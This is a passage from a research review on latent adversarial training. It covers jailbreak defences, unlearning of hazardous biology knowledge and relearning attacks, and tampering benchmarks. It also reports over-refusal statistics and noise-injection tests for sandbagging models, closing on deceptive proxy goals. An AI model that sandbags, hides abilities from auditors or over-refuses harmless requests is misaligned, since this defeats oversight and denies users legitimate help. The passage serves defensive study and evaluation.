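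| Model | No defence | Reminder | Sparse-feature steering | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

On Qwen, LAT beat steering at this setting on both safety and ability. It made the other three models much safer than steering did but reduced their ability more, possibly because the training lacked the usual safeguards for ordinary behaviour. On Llama, the simple reminder outperformed steering, which shows that comparing a defence only with no defence can mislead.

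Steering has the practical advantage that a developer can adjust its strength without retraining. Assogba and colleagues report that stronger settings on Llama came close to LAT's safety with much less damage. The PAIR attack was harder to stop. With the same ten-point limit, steering raised Llama's safety under PAIR only from 17 to 32. The detailed PAIR results do not include LAT.

### Personality statements in place of harmful requests

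Le and colleagues' personality training, from May 2026, uses no harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, revised the method in July. They kept only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with them while the adversary pushed it to agree.

On Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreaks to nearly zero in 30 training steps, with little change in ability. The same settings worked less well on Mistral-7B, which started with weaker safety training. After eight steps, the success rate had fallen from 78 to 3 per cent for GCG, but only from 79 to 33 per cent for direct requests and from 73 to 25 per cent for PAIR.

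The training prompt could have taught the model to refuse, because it allowed the model to decline to answer statements that conflicted with its values and included a sentence for doing so. When the researchers removed this permission and trained again, direct requests still succeeded only 4 per cent of the time.

Other checks make it less certain that the personality traits explain the improvement. Models trained on shuffled answers, irrelevant traits or even reversed traits also became hard to jailbreak eventually, but they lost much of their ability. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect damage to the model as well as better judgement. In the May experiments, by contrast, reversing the traits had made some attacks more successful than they were on the original model.

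### Comparing results across research groups

Several groups have tested these defences on Llama-3-8B, so their results can be roughly compared. Each cell below shows the percentage before and after training. The GCG and PAIR columns show attack success rates, so lower is better. In the last two columns, higher is better.

| Defence | Tested by | GCG | PAIR | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
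| Targeted LAT | Sheshadri and colleagues (own method) | 19.7 → 0.9 | 8.9 → 3.3 | 63.8 → 61.3 | 100 → 99.8 |
| Targeted LAT | Yu and colleagues | 27.1 → 9.1 | 29.9 → 20.7 | 65.9 → 63.8 | 97.2 → 98.0 |
| Targeted LAT | Le and colleagues | 27 → 0 | 25 → 2 | 63.0 → 61.3 | 99 → 92 |
| CAT | Yu and colleagues | 27.1 → 11.8 | 29.9 → 16.1 | 65.9 → 65.0 | 97.2 → 96.6 |
| CAT | Le and colleagues | 27 → 1 | 25 → 26 | 63.0 → 60.5 | 99 → 92 |
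| R2D2 | Yu and colleagues | 27.1 → 22.5 | 29.9 → 19.4 | 65.9 → 64.4 | 97.2 → 90.2 |
| ReFAT | Yu and colleagues (own method) | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 65.9 → 65.2 | 97.2 → 97.6 |
| Personality statements | Le and colleagues (own method) | 27 → 0 | 25 → 3 | 63.0 → 61.4 | 99 → 99 |

LAT reduced the success of both attacks in all three tests, and MMLU scores fell by only about two points each time. The ranking of the defences is much less certain. The groups used different harmful requests, graders and sets of harmless prompts, and the results for a single defence vary widely. PAIR succeeded against LAT 2 per cent of the time in one test and 21 per cent in another. CAT looks better than LAT against PAIR in Yu and colleagues' results but far worse in Le and colleagues'.

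Estimates of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, differ even more. Yu and colleagues used XSTest, whose prompts sound risky but are easy to recognise as harmless, and the LAT model answered 98 per cent of them. Le and colleagues used a harder collection, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, and Llama-3 trained with LAT refused almost every prompt. A developer who tested only on XSTest would conclude that LAT does not cause over-refusal.

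The personality method had mixed results on the harder collection. On Llama-3, the May version refused almost as many prompts as LAT. On Qwen3-8B, the July version refused 66 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the original model and 99 per cent for LAT. Both the method and the model changed between these tests, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

Published results differ most for LAT on Llama-2-7B. Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 96.2 per cent of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. The model that Le and colleagues tested scored only 13 per cent, and its MT-Bench score fell from 63 to 19 out of 100. Such a large difference probably reflects the training settings or the system prompt as well as the choice of test questions, so developers can't rely on the published figures to predict how useful a particular model will remain.

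## Making unlearned knowledge harder to recover

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still know how. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that attackers can't recover it by getting past the refusals or by downloading the weights and fine-tuning them, but it usually fails. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts, and recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), fine-tuning on unrelated tasks or storing the weights at lower precision can also bring the knowledge back. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sometimes a prompt emphasising the relevant keywords is enough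 to recover much of what a model had supposedly forgotten.

### How a model can hide what it knows

A language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same number is added to every score. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and moving the hidden state one unit along some direction $v$ adds (2, 2, 2) to their scores. The network could store the answer to a forbidden question along $v$ without affecting its output. If fine-tuning then changed (2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 3), moving the hidden state three units along $v$ would make the third token about 20 times as likely relative to the others.

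Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, state this in general form. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $Z$ the token the model produces and $C$ the text before it. Under certain assumptions about noise in the hidden state,

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S) \qquad\qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For each answer, $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden state along $v$, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around it, and $\mathsf{N}$ measures how widely these positions spread. The number $\varepsilon$ is zero when moving along $v$ adds the same amount to every score. Unlearning can therefore remove the answer from the output by making $\varepsilon$ zero. The hidden state can still keep the answer, because the second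 bound doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

To find out whether real models do this, the researchers trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer of several unlearned models, using 80 per cent of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. When one test question asked for the year of a party held in 2005, a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, answered "2004", but the new output layer at layer 28 gave 2005. RMU had seemed to remove the knowledge when tested with simpler probes that only chose between given answers, but the new output layers recovered a good deal of it. The main comparison didn't include a model that had never seen the material, so some of the recovered answers may be guesses or things the new layers learned in training.

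Latent attacks target this hidden knowledge by perturbing the model's activations to make the forgotten text predictable again. If the perturbation draws on the same stored knowledge that relearning would recover, training against it should damage that knowledge. But if the bound on the perturbation is too loose, the adversary can write the next word directly into the activations, and the model might learn to ignore these inserted answers while its stored knowledge stays intact.

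### Forgetting Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They started from Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a method by Eldan and Russinovich that rewrites the books in generic terms and fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. Their baseline, WHP-C, is a contrastive version that also trains the model to predict the original text badly. They ran WHP-C with and without latent attacks.

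They then measured how familiar the model still was with the books, using basic questions, the same questions in Spanish, jailbreak prompts, prompts that included a summary of the books, and prompts that included short passages from them. All figures are percentages, and lower familiarity is better.

| Model | MMLU | Basic | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
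| Original | 46.7 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| WHP | 46.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| WHP-C | 45.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| WHP-C with LAT | 43.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

WHP alone produced most of the drop in familiarity scores. Latent attacks lowered every score further, though the difference for passages is within the margin of error. The largest improvement was for summaries, where the contrastive baseline had done worse than plain WHP. The baseline had already lost 1.1 points on MMLU, and adding latent attacks lowered the score by another 1.7.

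The summary and passage scores are hard to interpret as forgetting. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter could answer some questions after reading a summary, so a model that can't may have learned to avoid the topic. All five tests also use only prompts, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

### Hazardous biology and cybersecurity

The second experiment did test relearning. It used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover knowledge related to dangerous work without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing would give a score of 25 per cent. The researchers used Zephyr-7B and added latent attacks to two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU.

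RMU moves activations toward a meaningless vector, which garbles the input to the later layers. In a network with two activations, that vector might be (3.9, 5.2), and the activations for passages about two different viruses would both end up near it. The later layers then can't distinguish the passages, so the model can't answer questions about either virus. RMU doesn't require removing the knowledge stored in the later layers, so a small weight change that stops the redirection could restore the model's answers.

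For the relearning attack, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on two examples from the forgotten documents, for up to 20 updates. They measured its score after 5, 10 and 20 updates and recorded the best one.

| Model | MMLU | Biology | Biology, relearned | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
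| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

Before relearning, latent attacks helped both methods and lowered RMU's scores to the level of guessing. They also made gradient ascent much less damaging to general ability.

Training on two examples still brought back most of the knowledge. On average, it closed 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model when unlearning had not used latent attacks, and 59.9 per cent when it had. Plain gradient ascent lost all its effect on biology after this relearning. RMU with latent attacks resisted relearning best, but about half of its biology gap and a third of its cybersecurity gap still closed.

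Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that latent attacks make models more resistant to relearning. In their RMU results, however, the models trained with latent attacks scored lower after relearning because they had started lower. Relearning added 18.4 points on biology without latent attacks and 18.0 with them, and 6.6 points on cybersecurity in both cases. With only three runs of each method, even the 7.3-point difference in RMU's final biology scores could be due to chance. In a later benchmark, RMU with latent attacks did no better than plain RMU.

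The test may also exaggerate how much biology returned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. RMU with latent attacks reached only 43 per cent after relearning, so relearning might have restored the model's test-taking habits more than its knowledge. Such habits can't fully explain the gradient-ascent scores of 55 and 63 per cent.

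### Perturbing weights, and other adversaries

Relearning changes a model's weights, so an adversary that perturbs the weights resembles it more closely than one that perturbs activations. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for this purpose:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

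Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights $\theta$, and $\rho$ limits its size. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is high when the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$, weighted by $\lambda$, protects everything else. The goal is to find weights at which no change within this limit brings the knowledge back, but an attacker who fine-tunes for long enough can move the weights further than $\rho$. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) also reports that NPO with SAM often makes models much less useful. Its method aims to improve the balance between unlearning and usefulness through robustness in both activations and weights.

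Unlearned knowledge may also be easy to relearn because unlearning changes the wrong part of the activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mostly alter the few directions along which activations vary most, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation were harder to reverse, and a method that concentrated on those directions reduced recovery on both WMDP subjects.

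Random noise is also used against a side effect of unlearning. The model can fail on harmless questions that happen to contain a word from the forgotten text, with the word acting much like a backdoor trigger. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that adding noise while training on the retained text reduces this problem.

*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from RMU's) is the closest descendant of Sheshadri and colleagues' method. Its adversary perturbs the hidden states by projected gradient descent, and worked best at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B. The adversary stays off during warm-up and afterwards acts only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is small, because early attacks made training unstable. A separate penalty discourages updates that would improve forgetting but damage retained knowledge.

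The AGTAO paper included LAT among its baselines. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU scored 28.2 per cent, LAT 26.4 and AGTAO 25.3, all close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The methods differed more in how they affected harmless cybersecurity knowledge. LAT cut the MMLU score from 65 to 46 per cent, while AGTAO raised it slightly to 68. AGTAO's scores also rose more slowly than those of LAT or RMU during relearning. But for LAT, the paper cites Abbas and colleagues' study of refusals, which used untargeted attacks, so the baseline may not be the targeted method designed for unlearning.

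TOFU tests whether models can forget invented authors, but a low score on its measure of remaining memory may not mean the information is gone. AGTAO scored 0.01, LAT 0.05 and RMU 0.14, while a model that had never seen the authors scored 0.29. A model that had lost the information should score about the same as one that never had it. The much lower scores suggest that training taught the models to avoid the right answers, which could require keeping some trace of them.

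Reisizadeh and colleagues train against another kind of adversary, which trains new output layers to read the forgotten text from the model's activations without perturbing them. The model then learns to make that text harder to read. After relearning on a set of news articles, their model scored 26.8 on word-for-word recall, compared with 41.3 for SAM, and 45.3 on questions about the articles, compared with 50.1 for SAM. They describe these as reductions of 61 and 19 per cent, but the figures in their table give 35 and 10 per cent. On TOFU, their method did no better than NPO after relearning. They did not test LAT.

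### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacks certain knowledge actually removes that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the English-only model's on both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to match the English-only model's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Evidently, the bilingual model's original weights still held knowledge of Korean, and training the new network to match the outputs did not transfer it.

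This suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distil, meaning to train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage gave better protection but took more computation to repair. In the small-scale experiments, the strongest setting matched the robustness of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

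The Gemma-2-2B experiment used $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning of WMDP but lowered MMLU by 4.88 per cent, and other methods reached a similar balance between the two. The comparisons included SAM and two other robust unlearning methods but not LAT. Latent attacks could still be useful before distillation, because the distilled model tends to do better when the unlearned model has forgotten more and kept more of its other abilities. Adding latent attacks to gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B improved both forgetting and retention.

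### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid the problem by removing the relevant documents from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, training models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier to restore some of the harmless ones. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training and did not reduce the models' general ability.

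They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction. They tested circuit breaking with and without latent attacks at six layers. Both versions performed about equally well overall, though the one with latent attacks resisted some prompt-based attacks better. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid both versions but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood.

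That protection is weaker than it sounds, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the computation. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking could, with or without latent attacks, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied in the prompt.

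According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that undoing pretraining data filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing post-training methods, and that filtering suppresses unwanted knowledge more in larger models. Filtering whole documents also discards good text, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

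Other researchers intervene during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines biology knowledge to particular weights as a model learns, then deletes those weights. A 254-million-parameter model treated this way took 350 steps to relearn biology, compared with 350 after strict data filtering and 325 after weak filtering. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. At every model size tested, this combination was more than twice as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as filtering alone or RMU.

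## Testing what remains: attacks on activations and weights

*Model tampering* means eliciting behaviour by changing a model's activations or weights instead of its input. One form is fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether its knowledge returns. An evaluator can also perturb the activations, as a LAT adversary does, or *prune* the model by deleting some of its weights. If a small change brings the suppressed behaviour back, training probably hid it instead of removing it.

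Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, so for these models such tests measure a direct risk. Users of a closed model can only send it prompts, but tampering still gives an indirect estimate of how badly the model could behave. Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst output they find is only a lower limit. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares tampering to the way engineers design buildings for several times the expected load. The indirect use is closer to the original purpose of LAT, which was to protect against unforeseen inputs.

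### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65 models. The original model answered 70 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. They included GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, and a manually written introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. The other six were tampering attacks.

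| Tampering attack | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | Adds one learned perturbation to the embeddings of the sentence that introduces the questions |
| Latent perturbation | Does the same to the activations at layer 5 |
| Pruning | Deletes the 15 per cent of weights that matter least, judged by their size and the activations they multiply |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains a low-rank adapter on Wikipedia text |
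| Adapter fine-tuning | Trains a low-rank adapter on biology papers |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on biology papers |

Tampering also took less compute than GCG, which needed at least 5,120 forward passes. The latent attack needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and fine-tuning took at most a few dozen updates.

None of the eight methods withstood every attack. For seven of them, the strongest tampering attack raised the best checkpoint's score to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its score reached only 36 per cent, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points.

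### Estimating what unseen prompts could do

To test whether tampering with a model gives any information about prompt attacks, Che and colleagues recorded how far each of 11 attacks raised the score of each of 65 models. They analysed the resulting table with principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce most of the variation in the data. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three patterns would have accounted for about 3/11, or 27 per cent.

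This suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses, so testing some of them gives information about the others. But the 65 models are mostly successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would. The prompt attacks also had very similar results, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, which alone would produce a few dominant patterns.

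An evaluator also wants to know whether tampering gives a safe upper estimate of how well prompt attacks can do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The researchers then tried an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the co-authors affiliated with it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

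These patterns are empirical, and a stronger prompt attack could break them. The prompt attacks all had to add the same text to every question, whereas a real attacker can tailor each prompt. In a smaller experiment on nine chat models, single-turn tampering attacks did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

The upper estimate can also be too loose to be useful. A model trained with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, scored 26 per cent. The best prompt attack raised this to 28 per cent, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. The developer of a closed model would learn from this that the knowledge was still there, but not whether some undiscovered prompt could bring out much of it.

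Milder tampering may be better for ranking models. The success of the embedding, latent, pruning and benign fine-tuning attacks correlated with the success of the five prompt attacks. Only pruning and benign fine-tuning also clearly correlated with the institute's attack. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of a model's worst case from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average case.

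### RMU with and without latent attacks

Two of the eight methods were RMU and RMU with latent adversarial training, so this benchmark repeats part of Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiment on another model. The figures are percentage scores on the WMDP biology questions, and lower is better.

| Experiment | Method | Before attack | After strongest tampering | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
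| Sheshadri and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 |
| | RMU with LAT | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 |
| Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | RMU | 26 | 57 | 31 |
| | RMU with LAT | 32 | 64 | 32 |

The final scores point in opposite directions, but in Che and colleagues' experiment, as in the earlier one, tampering raised scores by about as much whether or not training had included latent attacks. The results therefore differ on how well latent attacks help a model forget in the first place, and neither experiment is good evidence that these attacks make the forgetting harder to reverse.

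Several differences could explain the starting scores. Che and colleagues took each method's checkpoint with the highest *unlearning score*, which rewards forgetting and subtracts any loss of general ability:

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. $W$ is the biology score as a fraction, and $U$ is a weighted average of three general ability tests, with MT-Bench counting for half. RMU scores (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84. With latent attacks, the model kept slightly more general ability but forgot less, so it scores (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.73. Choosing checkpoints by this score can favour one that has forgotten less but writes better.

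The adversary's strength may matter more. Sheshadri and colleagues found that RMU failed to unlearn when the adversary was too strong, so they had to reduce the bound on its perturbations. Che and colleagues list the same settings for both versions of RMU and don't give a perturbation bound, so it is hard to tell whether they tuned the adversary well for the new model. They had no obvious reason to handicap latent adversarial training, since Casper and Ewart worked on both papers.

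The fine-tuning attacks differed too. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on two examples for up to 20 updates, while Che and colleagues tried eight configurations on biology papers, with up to 400 passages and 50 updates. This difference probably explains why more knowledge returned in the later experiment. The six- or seven-point gaps between the methods could be partly due to chance, because Che and colleagues' figures appear to come from one training run per method.

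### Tampering with refusals

For chat models that refuse harmful requests, the most thorough test is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It ran eight fine-tuning attacks and one attack that perturbs the embeddings on 21 open models, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training. For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and number of updates. Such a search took too much compute for the embedding attack, so they used one published configuration.

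StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that agrees to everything but can no longer give useful help. In the most harmful configuration found for Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

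Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended model refused about 10 per cent of harmful requests. Several defended versions, including the one with latent adversarial training, refused roughly 9 to 13 per cent. TAR refused 38 per cent, but it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model.

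Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Harmful adapter fine-tuning raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) report a slightly more favourable figure for LAT. They tested models throughout 500 updates of fine-tuning, each time multiplying the share of hazardous biology questions a model got wrong by its average score on three general tests. A model that got 40 per cent of the biology questions wrong and scored 75 per cent on the general tests would receive 0.30. Over the whole attack, the LAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316.

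That difference is too small to count as an improvement. Each test had 100 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of up to five percentage points. The undefended model also came from a different release of Llama. Phi-3-mini, which had no special defence, scored higher than either Llama model, at 0.358.

### Adding noise to find hidden abilities

Unlike fine-tuning and optimised perturbations, random noise requires no examples of the behaviour or of related text, so evaluators have tried it as a test for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) adds increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and measures its score at each level. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so if the score rises, the model may have been sandbagging.

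One explanation is that a sandbagging model has to work out the right answer and then avoid giving it, and noise may disrupt the second step before the first. An outside evaluator could run the test without seeing the weights, as long as the developer adds the noise.

Tice and colleagues tried this on models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag on multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that noise could raise the models' scores, and they describe this effect as a reliable sign of sandbagging across models.

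When a model scores below chance, a higher score after adding noise does not necessarily show that the noise recovered an ability. For example, a model might avoid the right answer so consistently that it scores 5 per cent on four-choice questions. That score would already show that the model could identify the right answers. Enough noise to make it answer at random would raise its score to 25 per cent without recovering any ability. Only a score well above 25 per cent would show that the noise had recovered some.

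The signal may also be less reliable than Tice and colleagues suggest. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B, reports that the score on school mathematics problems rose for some random seeds but not for others. The Alignment Forum post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that noise usually makes models produce false information too. An occasional correct answer is still useful if someone can recognise it. Developers who can measure performance could, for instance, pick out the good answers that appear under noise and train the model to give them.

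Noise is a poor test for a hidden trigger because it barely moves any single activation, as the hidden-switch example showed. It can disrupt a behaviour that is already active, such as deliberately avoiding correct answers, but it is unlikely to turn on a specific dormant behaviour.

### When the behaviour returns

A successful attack may have put the answer into the model instead of finding it there, a problem called *forced answers*. For example, a targeted adversary with a large enough bound can make the model reproduce instructions it never knew, because the perturbation carries information from the target text.

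Forcing is even easier on multiple-choice questions, because a perturbation only has to favour one of four letters. Che and colleagues therefore used *universal* perturbations, which have to work on every question. A perturbation that always favours C would fail this test, since C is usually wrong.

The attack could still memorise the answers to the questions used to find it. Che and colleagues optimised their attack on 64 questions, and storing the answers to 64 four-choice questions takes only 128 bits, far less than thousands of activations can hold. The evaluator therefore needs to score the attack on new questions. On 400 of them, a model that only guesses would average 25 per cent, with a standard error of about two points, so a score of 40 per cent could not plausibly be luck.

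The recovered accuracy might still come from something other than knowledge of biology, such as the habit of choosing the longest answer, which alone scores 46 per cent on these questions. A universal perturbation could restore that habit and still pass the test on new questions. RMU's 34 per cent under the best prompt attack, or 39 per cent with latent attacks, could therefore reflect test-taking habits. The scores of 57 and 64 per cent after tampering are too high for this habit alone to explain.

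Fine-tuning raises a different concern. The model may learn the material from the attack itself, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A model trained on papers about dangerous viruses might learn something new, but a single update on 64 harmless passages could hardly teach it enough to gain 25 points on hazardous biology. The same reasoning applies to refusals. Training on 1,350 harmful answers teaches a model to comply, but Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary books, which don't teach compliance, also made models more harmful.

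The best control is a model that never learned the material. If the same attack raises an unlearned model's score much faster than the control's, the unlearned model must have kept something useful. Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment made this comparison, and a similar test could use O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as controls.

Even when an attack genuinely recovers an ability, that does not prove a user could elicit it with a prompt. The perturbed state may be one that no prompt produces, and Mishra and colleagues' theorems suggest that this is usually the case. For a closed model, recovery is a reason to look harder for a prompt that elicits the ability and to treat the ability as present when planning safeguards.

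### When it does not return

A model can pass a test because the attack was too weak. Hossain and colleagues also ran a limited version of their adapter attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2 per cent harmful data. Booster, a defence meant to limit the effects of harmful fine-tuning, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every model they defended with Booster scored at least 0.82, whatever Booster's settings.

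Developers are especially likely to underestimate attacks on their own defences. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in independent tests is several hundred. Conclusions can also change within one project. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* said that a defence called Triplet was often the most robust. The later version calls it CRL and reports an average score of 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as for the undefended model.

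A model that resists one kind of tampering may not resist another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although someone running an open model can change its internal representations with fewer resources and without any training. Conversely, a developer who tests only latent perturbations would miss weaknesses to fine-tuning. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the embedding attack did comparatively little harm to models of seven or eight billion parameters, while fine-tuning removed most of their refusals.

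A low harmfulness score can also mean that the model is incapable rather than safe. After tampering, small Qwen models refused about as often as large ones, but their answers were less harmful because they were less specific and less convincing. Evaluators therefore need to measure general ability before and after each attack.

When testing for sandbagging, evaluators may not know which ability to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one of five models correctly. Models that had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs were harder to catch than models that had learned from instructions to underperform. Neither fine-tuning on tasks where the models were not sandbagging nor training them not to refuse exposed them. According to the paper,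 a model that reasons about its own strategy might be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to resist the test.

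## Whether robust hidden states show that the intended goal was learned

Tampering tests measure whether unwanted behaviour comes back, but they don't directly reveal whether a model has learned the intended goal or a proxy. Jermyn hoped that an adversary with access to the hidden state could expose a deceptive model before anyone deployed it. The argument from robust hidden states to a good goal has three premises:

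1. A model with a dangerous proxy goal commits harmful acts by way of some internal state, such as a representation that nobody is checking its work.
2. The adversary can put the model into that state, or into one close enough to bring out the same behaviour.
3. Training against the perturbation removes the link between the state and the harmful act.

If all three hold, a model that behaves well under strong attacks no longer has such a link, which would be some evidence that it learned the intended goal.

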